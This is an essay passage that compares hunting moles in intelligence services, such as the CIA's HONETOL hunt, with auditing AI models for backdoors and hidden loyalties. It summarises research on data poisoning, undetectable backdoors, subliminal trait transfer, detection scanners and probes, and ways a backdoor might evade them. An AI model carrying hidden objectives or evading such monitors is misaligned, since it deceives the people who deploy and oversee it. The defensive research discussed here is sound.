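A model's internal activity might reveal a compromise that its answers don't. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues published an exercise in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and other teams, with varying degrees of access, tried to discover those objectives. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features a person can interpret, could recover the objective. It requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only chat with the model could not use it.

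Access alone doesn't guarantee success, though. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator tools for reading a model's internals, it did worse than with the best questioning tools, and sparse autoencoders helped very little. This was partly because the investigator sometimes neglected a tool or failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. It is hard to say how much better a team of human experts would have done.

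#### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 is narrower in scope. It looks for a backdoor with a fixed trigger and tries to recover the trigger. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data, and backdoored models turned out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner begins by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and letting it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. Much of the output resembles training data, and it often includes the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

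Next it puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score:

score = a × (attention from the question to the candidate) + b × (entropy of the output) + c × (log-likelihood of the normal answer)

The letters a, b and c are fixed weightings, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on one part of the text when it processes another. A backdoored model tends to process a trigger almost separately from the question, so attention between them is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the trigger pushes the model towards one planted response. The trigger also makes the normal answer less likely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

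Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Type of model | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

This is a strong result for a scanner that isn't given the trigger. It missed five of the fixed-phrase backdoors because it failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten. The lack of false positives is also encouraging, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

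The final check also requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. The researchers found the models that wrote insecure code by using software that detects it. They would have needed a different check for a model that leaked documents, for example.

In its summary of the work, Microsoft advises against treating the scanner as a complete solution. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and has no track record with models that process images. It would therefore be of little use to the border police, whose drones recognise a painted roof.

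#### Comparing two versions

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they propose comparing a suspect model with one believed to be clean.

Directly comparing a suspect model with a clean one would turn up too many harmless differences, so researchers first train the clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger for any hidden behaviour, so the clean model picks up only the suspect's ordinary behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for those where the internal activity still differs.

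One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The gap between the two models was about 200 standard deviations above normal on prompts that triggered this behavior, and nearly four on prompts that came close but didn't trigger it. The smaller figure may be more useful, because investigators who don't know the trigger are far more likely to try a prompt near it than one that sets it off.

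The method did less well on a model that reacts only to a meaningless code word. It scored 0.34, compared with 0.74 for the Harry Potter model, on a scale where 1 means that the ten groups of prompts ranked most suspicious were the right ones in the right order. A random order would score about 0.01. The researchers also included a few groups of test prompts because they were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. That assumption seems reasonable for Harry Potter, but someone testing the drones would have to think of including painted roofs.

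#### Catching the model in the act

Investigators may not need to know the trigger if they can detect when a model turns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting the turn as separate problems, and reports good results for detection. Researchers trained simple detectors, called linear probes, on a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, the probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an accuracy index above 0.99, even when their training examples gave no hint of the trigger. The polygraph example in the previous section assumed 0.90 on the same index.

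A probe could run on every drone in service and raise an alarm as the drone ignores a vehicle. The alarm may come too late to stop that vehicle, but early enough to protect the rest of the border. However, an attacker who knows about the probe may be able to train the backdoor to evade it, and a probe that works on one family of models may fail on another. If the fleet examined a million vehicles a day and the probe wrongly flagged one in a thousand, operators would also have a thousand false alarms to check each day.

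### Inspecting the training data

Training data may contain evidence of a compromise that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 conversations from data with different proportions of poison and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, really poisoned |
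|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are small, but inspecting the training data worked much better than questioning the models. An auditor who didn't know that a politician was involved could have found evidence in an afternoon. Finding one poisoned example is enough to start an investigation.

Finding poisoned examples would be much harder with realistic amounts of data. In each sample, two harmless conversations, about 2% of the harmless ones, also received the top rating. If that rate held in a collection of 10 million examples, 250 of them poisoned, the inspector would flag about 200,000 harmless examples and at most 250 poisoned ones. That is at least 800 false alarms for each real find, which is worse than the polygraph. But a second model can reread 200,000 examples quickly, and wrongly suspecting a training example doesn't lead to resignations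 or lawsuits, as wrongly suspecting a person can.

A broad loyalty might be easier to find this way than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger needed far more examples to instil their loyalty than a fixed trigger and response, which gives an inspector more chances to notice one. Their poisoned conversations were also fairly blatant, since they encouraged political violence, but a careful attacker would use something milder. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

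Inspecting the training data won't reveal an attack that didn't alter it. The engineer who swapped the drones' model file could have prepared the replacement on a private computer, leaving the supplier's training data unchanged. A state that buys its models may not even have the training data to inspect.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even better scanners and more patient auditors would miss some backdoors. Those improvements might still fix the failures described so far.

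"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests. The company then secretly sells a service to loan applicants, telling each one how to change a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model is certain to approve the loan.

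In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier h together with a secret key. A classifier here is a model that gives one of two verdicts, written +1 and −1. Anyone who has the key can take any input x and quickly find a nearly identical input x′ for which:

h(x′) = −h(x)

A backdoor counts as undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing would.

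Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, if the tester can only submit inputs and look at the verdicts. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier reverses its verdict if the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Comparing the classifier's verdicts with those of the clean original wouldn't help, and neither would seeing a few inputs that had already worked.

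This proof assumes, as much of computer security does, that the signatures are practically impossible to forge. It also assumes that the tester can't look inside the classifier, where the machinery for checking signatures might be visible.

For two fairly simple training methods, they proved something stronger. The backdoor remains undetectable even if the tester has all the weights and all the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. (One of the two methods is called random Fourier features, and the other trains a network with a single hidden layer.)

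Modern language models and drone vision systems use far larger networks and different training methods, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the stronger result extends to them. The theorem also doesn't protect the engineer who swapped the drones' file, since a hash comparison with the approved version would expose the swap however well hidden the backdoor was. The theorem matters most when no trusted copy exists because the trainer was dishonest from the start. A state in that position can't be certain from testing alone that its model is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers or demand a mathematical proof that the training ran correctly, although such proofs take much more computing than the training itself.

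*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker needs a good deal of control to get this kind of protection. Suppose an outsider can only plant poisoned examples, and the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. If the model learned the rule from the examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training again. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it that way. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and was also impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

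This is more useful after a backdoor has been discovered than before, because the defender needs inputs that are known to trigger it, and these usually come from an incident or a successful test. With enough of them, the border police could reconstruct the rule instead of banning one painted pattern after another.

### One suspect in place of thousands

An agency of 10,000 people has 10,000 suspects. If the same agency used 10,000 machines running one model, it would have one.

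Suppose a test of models were as accurate as the polygraph on its sensitive setting, catching 80% of the compromised and wrongly failing 16% of the clean. The machine agency would run a single test. If its model was clean, there would be a 16% chance of an unnecessary investigation. If its model was compromised, there would be a 20% chance that the test would miss it and leave all 10,000 machines serving the enemy. By contrast, if ten of the human agency's staff were spies, its tests would almost never miss all ten.

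Most alarms can still be false if few model versions are compromised. If one version in a hundred were compromised, about 20 clean versions would fail the test for each compromised one it caught. But a model version is a file, so investigators can keep testing it after an alarm without wrecking a person's career or frightening colleagues. They can also combine tests that have little in common, such as questioning the model, scanning its weights and reading its training data. The errors of these tests should be more independent than those of two polygraphs of the same nervous person, unless the attacker knew about all the tests and prepared for each.

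A state could limit the damage from an undetected backdoor by using models from several developers, so that one backdoor would turn only some of its machines. But it would have more models to audit, more false alarms, and more developers whose staff an enemy could recruit.

Those staff may also be its best source of information. About half of the American spies in the previous section were discovered because somebody on the other side talked. An engineer who altered a model might be reported by a former wife, or by a defector from the foreign service that paid him. A defector who knew nothing about triggers or weights might still know whom the model was meant to favour. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, questioning worked only with that knowledge.

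## Working out how far the compromise reaches

A state that has found one turned officer or altered model still has to work out who or what else is compromised, and what damage they have already done. An investigator who knows only about the colonel in the president's guard must suspect all twelve officers the colonel promoted, though he recruited only two of them, and anyone those officers have promoted. Three years of guard rosters and travel plans may also be in foreign hands. Checking the files on the 600 border drones can identify every drone that carries the altered model, but not the vehicles that have already driven past those drones.

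### The CIA's search for "Sasha"

In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected to the CIA in Helsinki. According to *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), a study the CIA declassified in 2019, he knew of one Soviet spy connected with the agency, a man called "Sasha" who had worked in Germany. He thought the man's surname sounded Polish, began with K and ended in "ski". In his early debriefings he said the KGB had no agent in the CIA at the level of a country desk or above.

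The CIA showed Golitsyn a list of its people with Slavic names, and he immediately pointed to Klibanski, the birth name of Peter Karlow, an officer who had served in Germany. The FBI investigated Karlow and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign, and he did. In February 1964 Golitsyn came up with more details, which led to Igor Orlov. Orlov had worked for the CIA in Germany under the name Kopatskiy, as a contract agent rather than a staff member, and had since left.

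The hunt continued because James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, didn't believe that Orlov was the only mole. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, thinks Angleton had good reason to presume that the KGB had got into the CIA. Between 1959 and 1963, Western services lost agents and uncovered spies in their own ranks. Angleton had also seen Britain control German agents during the Second World War and use them to feed Berlin false reports. He thought the KGB was doing the same to the CIA, and that to do it well it would need moles who could report what the CIA believed.

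In October 1964 Golitsyn told the CIA's director that five particular people were KGB moles and that there might be 30. The next month the CIA and FBI set up a joint investigation called HONETOL. The FBI pulled out in February 1965 because it didn't believe Golitsyn.

According to Royden, only the Orlov lead came from anything Golitsyn had learned in the KGB. He identified the others by reading CIA personnel and operational files, which Angleton had helped him get, and reasoning about what the KGB would probably have done. His suspects had all served in Berlin in the late 1950s. One of them, David Murphy, ran the CIA's Soviet division and had refused to show Golitsyn certain files. Murphy was suspected even though he himself believed in the great Soviet deception.

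Paul Garbler, the CIA's first station chief in Moscow, came under suspicion because he had handled Orlov in Berlin. Garbler thought he had recruited Orlov, but Angleton's investigators assumed the reverse. The journalist David Wise told Garbler's story at a 2012 conference, recorded in the Wilson Center's *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (2014).

Suspicion spreads easily along links like this. Robarge told the same conference that investigators look for people who knew somebody who knew somebody, which almost inevitably produces a large number of suspects. If each suspect leads to 20 colleagues and each colleague to 20 more, the second step can add up to 400 people. Stalin's police arrested Red Army officers because of such links, while the CIA mostly opened files. Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders* reports that some 40 officers in the Soviet division came under suspicion and that the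 CIA seriously investigated 14. According to the article, the CIA's only grounds were that they had Russian origins or, because of what Golitsyn had said, names beginning with K.

### What HONETOL cost

HONETOL and the rest of the search for Sasha caught no serving CIA officer. After Moscow and a spell at headquarters, Garbler was posted to Trinidad. Richard Kovich, another of the five, had his career frozen even though the FBI saw no basis for investigating him. In 1981 Congress passed a law to compensate both men. CIA staff called it the Mole Relief Act. Congress later passed a second law for Karlow, who had spent 26 years trying to clear his name and received about $500,000.

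Many others got nothing. According to the Deseret News, Wise's book *Molehunt* counts more than 120 damaged or destroyed careers, three times the number of suspects in Time's account. The larger number may include people whom the CIA never formally suspected but moved into pointless jobs. Such an officer might never learn why his promotions had stopped.

The hunt also spread to Canada. The Intercept's *Wilderness of Mirrors* quotes an internal memo on Leslie Bennett, a senior counterintelligence officer in the Canadian police. Angleton thought highly of Bennett until Golitsyn read some Canadian files, wrote down three names and settled on Bennett's. Angleton then pushed the Canadians to get rid of him. A CIA examiner judged that Bennett had passed a polygraph test, but Bennett had already been forced to retire. There was a real spy among the Canadians, whom they later caught, but he had no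 connection to Bennett.

The damage to operations against the Soviet Union is harder to measure. The CIA asked John Hart, a retired officer, to review the affair in 1976, and his study explains how the theory did harm. Intelligence officers normally trust a source more when an independent source confirms what he says. Angleton's circle thought the KGB controlled nearly all the sources, so corroboration made them more suspicious of a tip, because the KGB could have coordinated the stories.

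Hart gives the example of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. Nosenko suggested that the CIA try to recruit two of his friends, Soviet officials in New York and Paris. Other sources confirmed that both men might be open to an approach, and the Soviet division took this confirmation as evidence that the KGB was offering them as bait. The CIA treated Nosenko as a fake and confined him for more than three years, then decided in 1968 that he was genuine. By then, according to Royden, he had supplied information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 KGB agents or contacts.

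Senior officers told Hart that the theory had set the agency's work back by several years. Hart said "Nobody knows" how many more Soviet agents and defectors the CIA might have gained without it. He admitted that he had not had time to go through most of the case files.

Wise goes further and says the hunt brought operations to a "screeching halt". The other well-known account, Tom Mangold's *Cold Warrior*, concludes that Angleton damaged counterintelligence in several Western services. Robarge calls Mangold's book the "prosecution's brief". But Cram (1993), who had spent six years writing the CIA's classified history of Angleton's staff, calls it accurate and fair in *Of Moles and Molehunters*.

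Robarge is probably the best guide to whether the work stopped, because he has seen the internal records. He told the Wilson Center conference that the Soviet division kept running operations throughout, that there were warnings of a decline, and that activity picked up again around 1970. So "paralysed" is too strong, but the work does seem to have slowed for several years at the height of the Cold War.

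### The case for Angleton

Tennent Bagley, Murphy's former deputy and one of the officers who handled Nosenko, defended Angleton at the conference. He said that every investigation had followed a specific lead and that ignoring those leads would have been negligent. Outsiders don't know what most of the leads were, so they can't say that the suspicions were baseless. Bagley added that the CIA had at least two moles in Angleton's time, and that there was circumstantial evidence of two more. He also denied that there had been any paralysis, though he was partly defending his own record.

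Richard Helms, who directed the CIA for much of the hunt, defended Angleton differently, telling Time that it spoke well for him that nobody had penetrated the CIA on his watch. Helms and Bagley can't both be right. Cram names two people who did penetrate the agency in that period, a long-term Chinese agent and Karl Koecher, who worked for the Czechs. Bagley says, though, that Koecher started only as Angleton was leaving. HONETOL found neither agent. Robarge thinks that Angleton was so fixed on the Soviets that he largely ignored the Chinese, the Czechs and others.

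The defenders have a better point about the aftermath. An agency that has accused many innocent people may be slow to look for the next guilty one. The CIA reacted against Angleton so strongly that counterintelligence became a place to put problem employees, and the agency's inspector general later blamed an "Angleton syndrome" for hindering the search for Aldrich Ames. If that is right, HONETOL was partly responsible for how long Ames was able to spy, which was nine years.

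### Why nobody can prove a mole hunt complete

Suppose investigators think there is a chance p that a mole is present, and their hunt would find him with probability d. If they find nobody, then:

chance that there is still a mole = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If there is a 50% chance that an organization has a mole, and a hunt would catch a mole 80% of the time, then a hunt that finds nobody still leaves about a 17% chance that there is one. Raising the detection rate to 95% lowers that chance to about 5%. It reaches zero only if the hunt is certain to catch any mole there is.

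Under Angleton's theory, the hunt was almost bound to fail. The supposed moles were senior enough to warn the KGB, which would send false defectors to mislead investigators. That puts d close to zero, so the formula leaves p almost unchanged. Years of finding nothing therefore could not reassure anyone who believed the theory. Clare Petty, a member of Angleton's staff, eventually decided that Angleton must be either a fraud or a KGB agent.

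Catching one spy doesn't show that there are no others, either. Angleton's refusal to stop at Orlov looks foolish now, but Robert Hanssen was still undiscovered when the FBI arrested Ames in 1994. So a service has to choose when to stop looking. Royden warns against firm judgments that rest on reasoning alone, and by that standard the CIA should have stopped once it had followed up everything Golitsyn had actually seen.

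Even after a service identifies a traitor, it may be unable to establish what he gave away. Personnel files list the cases an officer worked on, and Orlov's were revealing. Robarge says the CIA had let him go for apparent incompetence because his operations kept failing. But personnel files don't record what an officer said in conversation. Kim Philby, the KGB's agent in British intelligence, visited the CIA 113 times while posted to Washington, and 22 of those visits included meetings with Angleton. The two men also had long lunches. Angleton either kept no record of what they discussed or destroyed it.

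### Counting the copies of a model

Copies of a model are much easier to check. Drones with the same weights and software will treat the same painted roof alike, so an investigator who finds the backdoor in one has found it in all.

The useful tool here is a version inventory, a list of every device with the fingerprint (hash) of the weights it runs and the date someone installed them. Suppose the border police discover the altered model two months after the swap and check the fleet:

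| What the check finds | Drones |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint matches the altered file | 571 |
| Fingerprint matches an older version, reinstalled during repairs | 22 |
| Fingerprint matches no known file | 4 |
| Missing or not responding | 3 |

The 571 drones have the altered model, and the 22 don't, though the older version may not be clean either (see choosing a checkpoint). The four unknown files need more work because a technician who compresses a model to fit a different chip changes its fingerprint but may leave the backdoor in place. So although a match proves that a drone carries the altered model, a drone without a match may still be compromised. A drone with compromised software could also report a false fingerprint, so technicians should read the file directly from its storage.

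This still leaves only seven drones in doubt after perhaps a day's work. HONETOL investigators spent years examining 40 people and couldn't determine whether all of them were loyal.

### Other models trained on the same data

If the compromise came from poisoned training data, other models may have it too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. They trained 72 language models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase.

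A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 compromised models of every size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

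An investigator therefore can't clear a model just because it is bigger than the one that failed, or because the bad data was a tiny part of its training data. The inventory needs to list the datasets used to train each model as well as the files.

The result also makes the source harder to find. At about 1,000 tokens per document, the largest training set would contain some 260 million documents. About one in a million of these was poisoned, so an inspector who read a random sample would probably miss them all. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, so there may be no large organisation to look for.

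If investigators know the trigger, an ordinary text search may find every document that contains it, and website records may show who posted them. But if the attacker also planted documents with a different trigger, the search will miss them, and the investigators will be in the position of the CIA after it identified Orlov.

The experiment is a limited guide to enforcers. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built took far more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers normally do afterwards.

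### Fine-tuned descendants

Suppose the border police lent the altered model to the coastguard, which fine-tuned it to recognise boats. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the coastguard's version has a new fingerprint and the inventory won't flag it, even though it may still ignore the painted pattern.

Souly and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, then continued its training on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they couldn't find a rule that predicted the rate. A descendant of a backdoored model may have lost the backdoor or kept it, so the state has to treat it as suspect and test it.

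To find the descendants, the state needs a record of which model each new one started from. The developer can easily keep this record if it starts early, but customers who download and modify a model may not tell anyone.

### Models that learned from another model's output

A model can also inherit traits from a model it isn't descended from. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, because this is a cheap way to copy a skill. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from output that seems unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning.

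*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes how subliminal learning works. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "owl" more often than before.

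In the original experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model, so that both started from the same weights. One explanation is that words and numbers are linked inside a model, so whatever makes a particular model more likely to say "owl" may also make it more likely to say "087". A student that starts from the same weights has the same links, so training it to write "087" more often also makes it more likely to say "owl". In a model with different weights, "087" may have no connection with owls.

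This matters because an investigator who inspected the student's training data would find only numbers. If the altered drone model had helped produce training data for its successor, the successor would be suspect even if every example looked harmless. Amjith and colleagues also cite work in which backdoors passed between models in this way.

Later research gives some reasons to worry less. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on LoRA, a common shortcut for fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

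new weights = original weights + (α ÷ r) × B × A

B and A are two thin grids of numbers, α scales the addition, and the rank r sets how much the addition can learn. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers.

| Rank | Answers that named a wolf after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
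| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

Subliminal learning disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. At rank 32, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the student had a system prompt in training but none in the test. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. But their results also suggest that an investigator who tests a student with the wrong system prompt might wrongly clear it.

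It is also unclear whether a student model would inherit a loyalty intact. Amjith and colleagues compared students of a teacher that loved cats with students of a teacher that hated them. When asked what animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly learned to bring up cats, whichever attitude the teacher had. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. A student of a disloyal model might therefore bring up a politician often without taking his side.

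The trait can also shift to a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes picked up a stronger preference for a related colour than for the teacher's own. An auditor who tested a student only for loyalty to one general might miss loyalty to his deputy.

Transfer can also happen without a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent between models with a common origin, but that it can occur between unrelated models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). So a state should first test the students that share a base model with the compromised teacher, and then the others.

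Amjith and colleagues offer one way to do this, which is to compare a student's weights with those of its base model and calculate which words the difference favours. This identified the inherited trait in nearly every student they tried, including students whose trait didn't show up in the pictures they helped to generate. All the students used LoRA at rank 8, though, so the method might work less well on a model trained another way.

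### Code and decisions

Replacing every compromised model doesn't undo the work those models have done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company that can't separate the bad code its model wrote from the good. Programmers normally keep a history of every change to their software. If that history also recorded which model version wrote each change, the company could at least list the suspect code. It would then have to find everything built on that code, including copies that people had pasted into other projects.

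A model's wrong decisions may be easier to find than a person's, because investigators can repeat them with a clean model. The border police could run the stored images from two months of patrols through a clean model and look for vehicles that the compromised model did not report. Investigators could not compare the work Aldrich Ames did in 1986 with how he would have done it in 1984, before he was recruited.

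At a million vehicles a day, two months of patrols would produce 60 million images. If two uncompromised versions of the model disagreed about one vehicle in 10,000, the police would have to look through about 6,000 harmless disagreements along with those caused by the compromise. A small team could do that in a week or two, and would soon notice the painted roofs.

But this works only if the drones kept the images. To save storage, a drone might keep only the pictures of vehicles it reported and delete the rest, including every picture of the vehicles it was altered to ignore. The police would then know which drones had been compromised and for how long, but not who had crossed the border.

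## Removing turned people by arrest, purge or rotation

A state usually has to act against turned enforcers before it knows who they all are. Suppose a defector tells the president's security service that the colonel of the guard is a foreign agent and that two of the twelve officers the colonel promoted are working with him, but doesn't say which two. The service could arrest the colonel, use him to mislead his handlers, keep suspects away from anything important, rotate the guard, or dismiss everyone connected with the colonel.

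### The choices

Arrest needs the most evidence, at least where courts are independent. The FBI had identified Aldrich Ames well before it had enough to convict him. A dictator can make arrests without evidence, but then he can't be sure he has the right man. Arresting the colonel also warns the two officers, whose handlers can tell them to do nothing for a year. The colonel might name them under questioning, but he might also name loyal officers out of spite, or because his interrogators keep demanding names.

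The service could instead leave the colonel in place and feed him false information, as Britain did with German agents during the Second World War. The service has to be certain that he is a spy, and his handlers must not suspect that he has been found out. It also has to let him report some true information, or they will stop believing him. This suits a desk officer better than a bodyguard, who could let an assassin in while the deception continues.

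False information can also help identify the other two. The service could tell each of the twelve officers a different time for the president's departure and see which times the enemy acts on. The service would learn nothing if the enemy didn't act, and the handlers might notice that their agents' reports conflicted.

To cut access, the service only needs to know who has access to what. It can make the cuts in a day, without accusing anyone, and reverse them later. But the leaks may stop while the spy stays in the service, as Ames did for eight years after the CIA restricted access in 1986. The method is also hard to apply to bodyguards, who need to be near the person they guard.

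The state can rotate people without identifying any suspects, but it needs enough people who can do each other's jobs. Everyone stays in service, including the traitors. If the state moves the whole guard to another post, the colonel's ring stays intact. If it splits the guard among three posts, the ring may stop working, but all three posts now have traitors.

For a purge, the state needs only a rule about whom to remove. Suppose a colonel promoted twelve officers and recruited two of them into a plot. Dismissing everyone he promoted would remove both recruits, along with ten loyal officers, but it would miss a driver he recruited and never promoted. The CIA's mole hunt of the 1960s could similarly have missed spies with no Soviet connections.

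### Why a ruler removes people he can't prove disloyal

Many purges remove far more than a dozen officers. In *Mass Purges*, Montagnes and Wolton (2019) use a mathematical model to explain why a ruler might rationally remove people on very weak evidence.

In the model, a ruler has many officials. Some are loyal, meaning they share his aims, and the others are opportunists or secret opponents. The ruler can't tell them apart and sees only whether each official succeeds or fails at an assigned task, such as meeting a quota. Working harder improves an official's chance of success, and loyal officials work harder because they care more about the result.

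This makes failure weak evidence of disloyalty. Some loyal officials fail and some disloyal ones succeed, but those who fail are, on average, less loyal than the people available to replace them. So the ruler gains by replacing those who fail, even though he can't prove anything against them. He stops when he expects that removing one more person would do him more harm than good.

The threat of a purge also changes how officials behave. While the ruler purges only people who fail, each official's effort, which is also his chance of success, is:

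effort = v + κ × (V + L)

Here v is how much the official values success for its own sake, κ is the share of failures that the ruler purges, V is the value of keeping the job, and L is the punishment that comes with a purge, from a fine to deportation or worse.

Montagnes and Wolton draw their graphs for a service in which a third of the officials are loyal, with v at 0.25 for loyal officials and zero for the rest. V then works out at about 0.03 for the loyal and zero for the others. Suppose that there are 900 officials and the ruler purges everyone who fails, so that κ is 1. The formula gives these results for a mild and a harsh punishment:

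| | Mild (L = 0.1) | Harsh (L = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal officials purged | 186 | 36 |
| Disloyal officials purged | 540 | 240 |
| Disloyal officials who survive | 60 | 360 |
| Share of survivors who are loyal | 66% | 42% |

The harsh purge makes everyone work much harder, so 624 officials succeed instead of 174. But it frightens disloyal officials into working almost as hard as loyal ones, and six times as many disloyal officials survive as under the mild purge. If the replacements are no more loyal than the original staff, the new service is about 40% loyal after either purge. If two thirds of the replacements are loyal, the new service is 66% loyal after the mild purge but only 50% loyal after the harsh one.

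With replacements that good, the ruler also has a reason to start purging officials who succeeded, since only 42% of them are loyal after the harsh threat. Montagnes and Wolton find that this happens when replacements are much better than existing staff and the ruler loses little by purging or using violence, so even good work doesn't keep an official safe. They quote Stalin's remark that "saboteurs disguise themselves by over-fulfilling the plan", which suggests he recognized that successful officials could be disloyal.

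This model fits foreign agents badly. It assumes that disloyal people care less about doing their jobs well, which is plausible for someone who joined the party to use its special shops. But a spy's handler wants him promoted and may pay him more when he is. If that makes him work harder than his loyal colleagues, purging the people who fail will raise the share of spies. The colonel did his job well for three years, so he would have survived such a purge.

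A spy can also wait until the purge is over. *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, by Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, applies a similar model to anti-corruption campaigns. In the model, if the ruler can easily detect embezzlement, nobody embezzles during the campaign, and a mass purge always increases the proportion of corrupt officials. This is possibly because corrupt officials have the most to gain from keeping their jobs until the campaign ends, so they work hardest in the meantime.

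The historical support for the theory is suggestive at best. Montagnes and Wolton report that Soviet purges in the 1930s expelled between 5% and 22% of party members, and that Mao's less violent campaigns expelled between 9% and 23%. These figures fit their prediction that more violent purges aren't always larger, but they would look much the same if violence and size were unrelated. The theory also doesn't cover purges based on visible traits such as religion or ethnicity, so it wouldn't cover dismissing everyone the colonel promoted.

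Montagnes and Wolton apply their model to the Great Terror of 1936–38, which Stalin's associates defended as a way to eliminate a fifth column, or hidden group of enemy supporters. They think such a violent purge may have made people work harder but was badly suited to finding traitors. That seems to me a correct reading of the model, though they don't say how many traitors there were.

### When rulers purge

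Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that a ruler tends to purge his officers when he has less reason to fear them. Officers can usually see a purge coming, and if they are strong enough to overthrow the ruler, they have a strong reason to do so before he weakens them.

Several rulers have lost power after trying to remove or weaken a military commander. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. The army refused to follow the new chief and took over within 17 hours. Uganda's president, Milton Obote, tried to weaken Idi Amin, his army commander, and lost power to him in 1971.

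Sudduth's model compares a coup's chance of success now, p₁, with its chance later if the ruler leaves the officers alone, p₂. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p₂ ÷ (1 + c). The officers will put up with the purge as long as waiting is no worse for them than striking now, so the largest purge that the ruler can get away with is:

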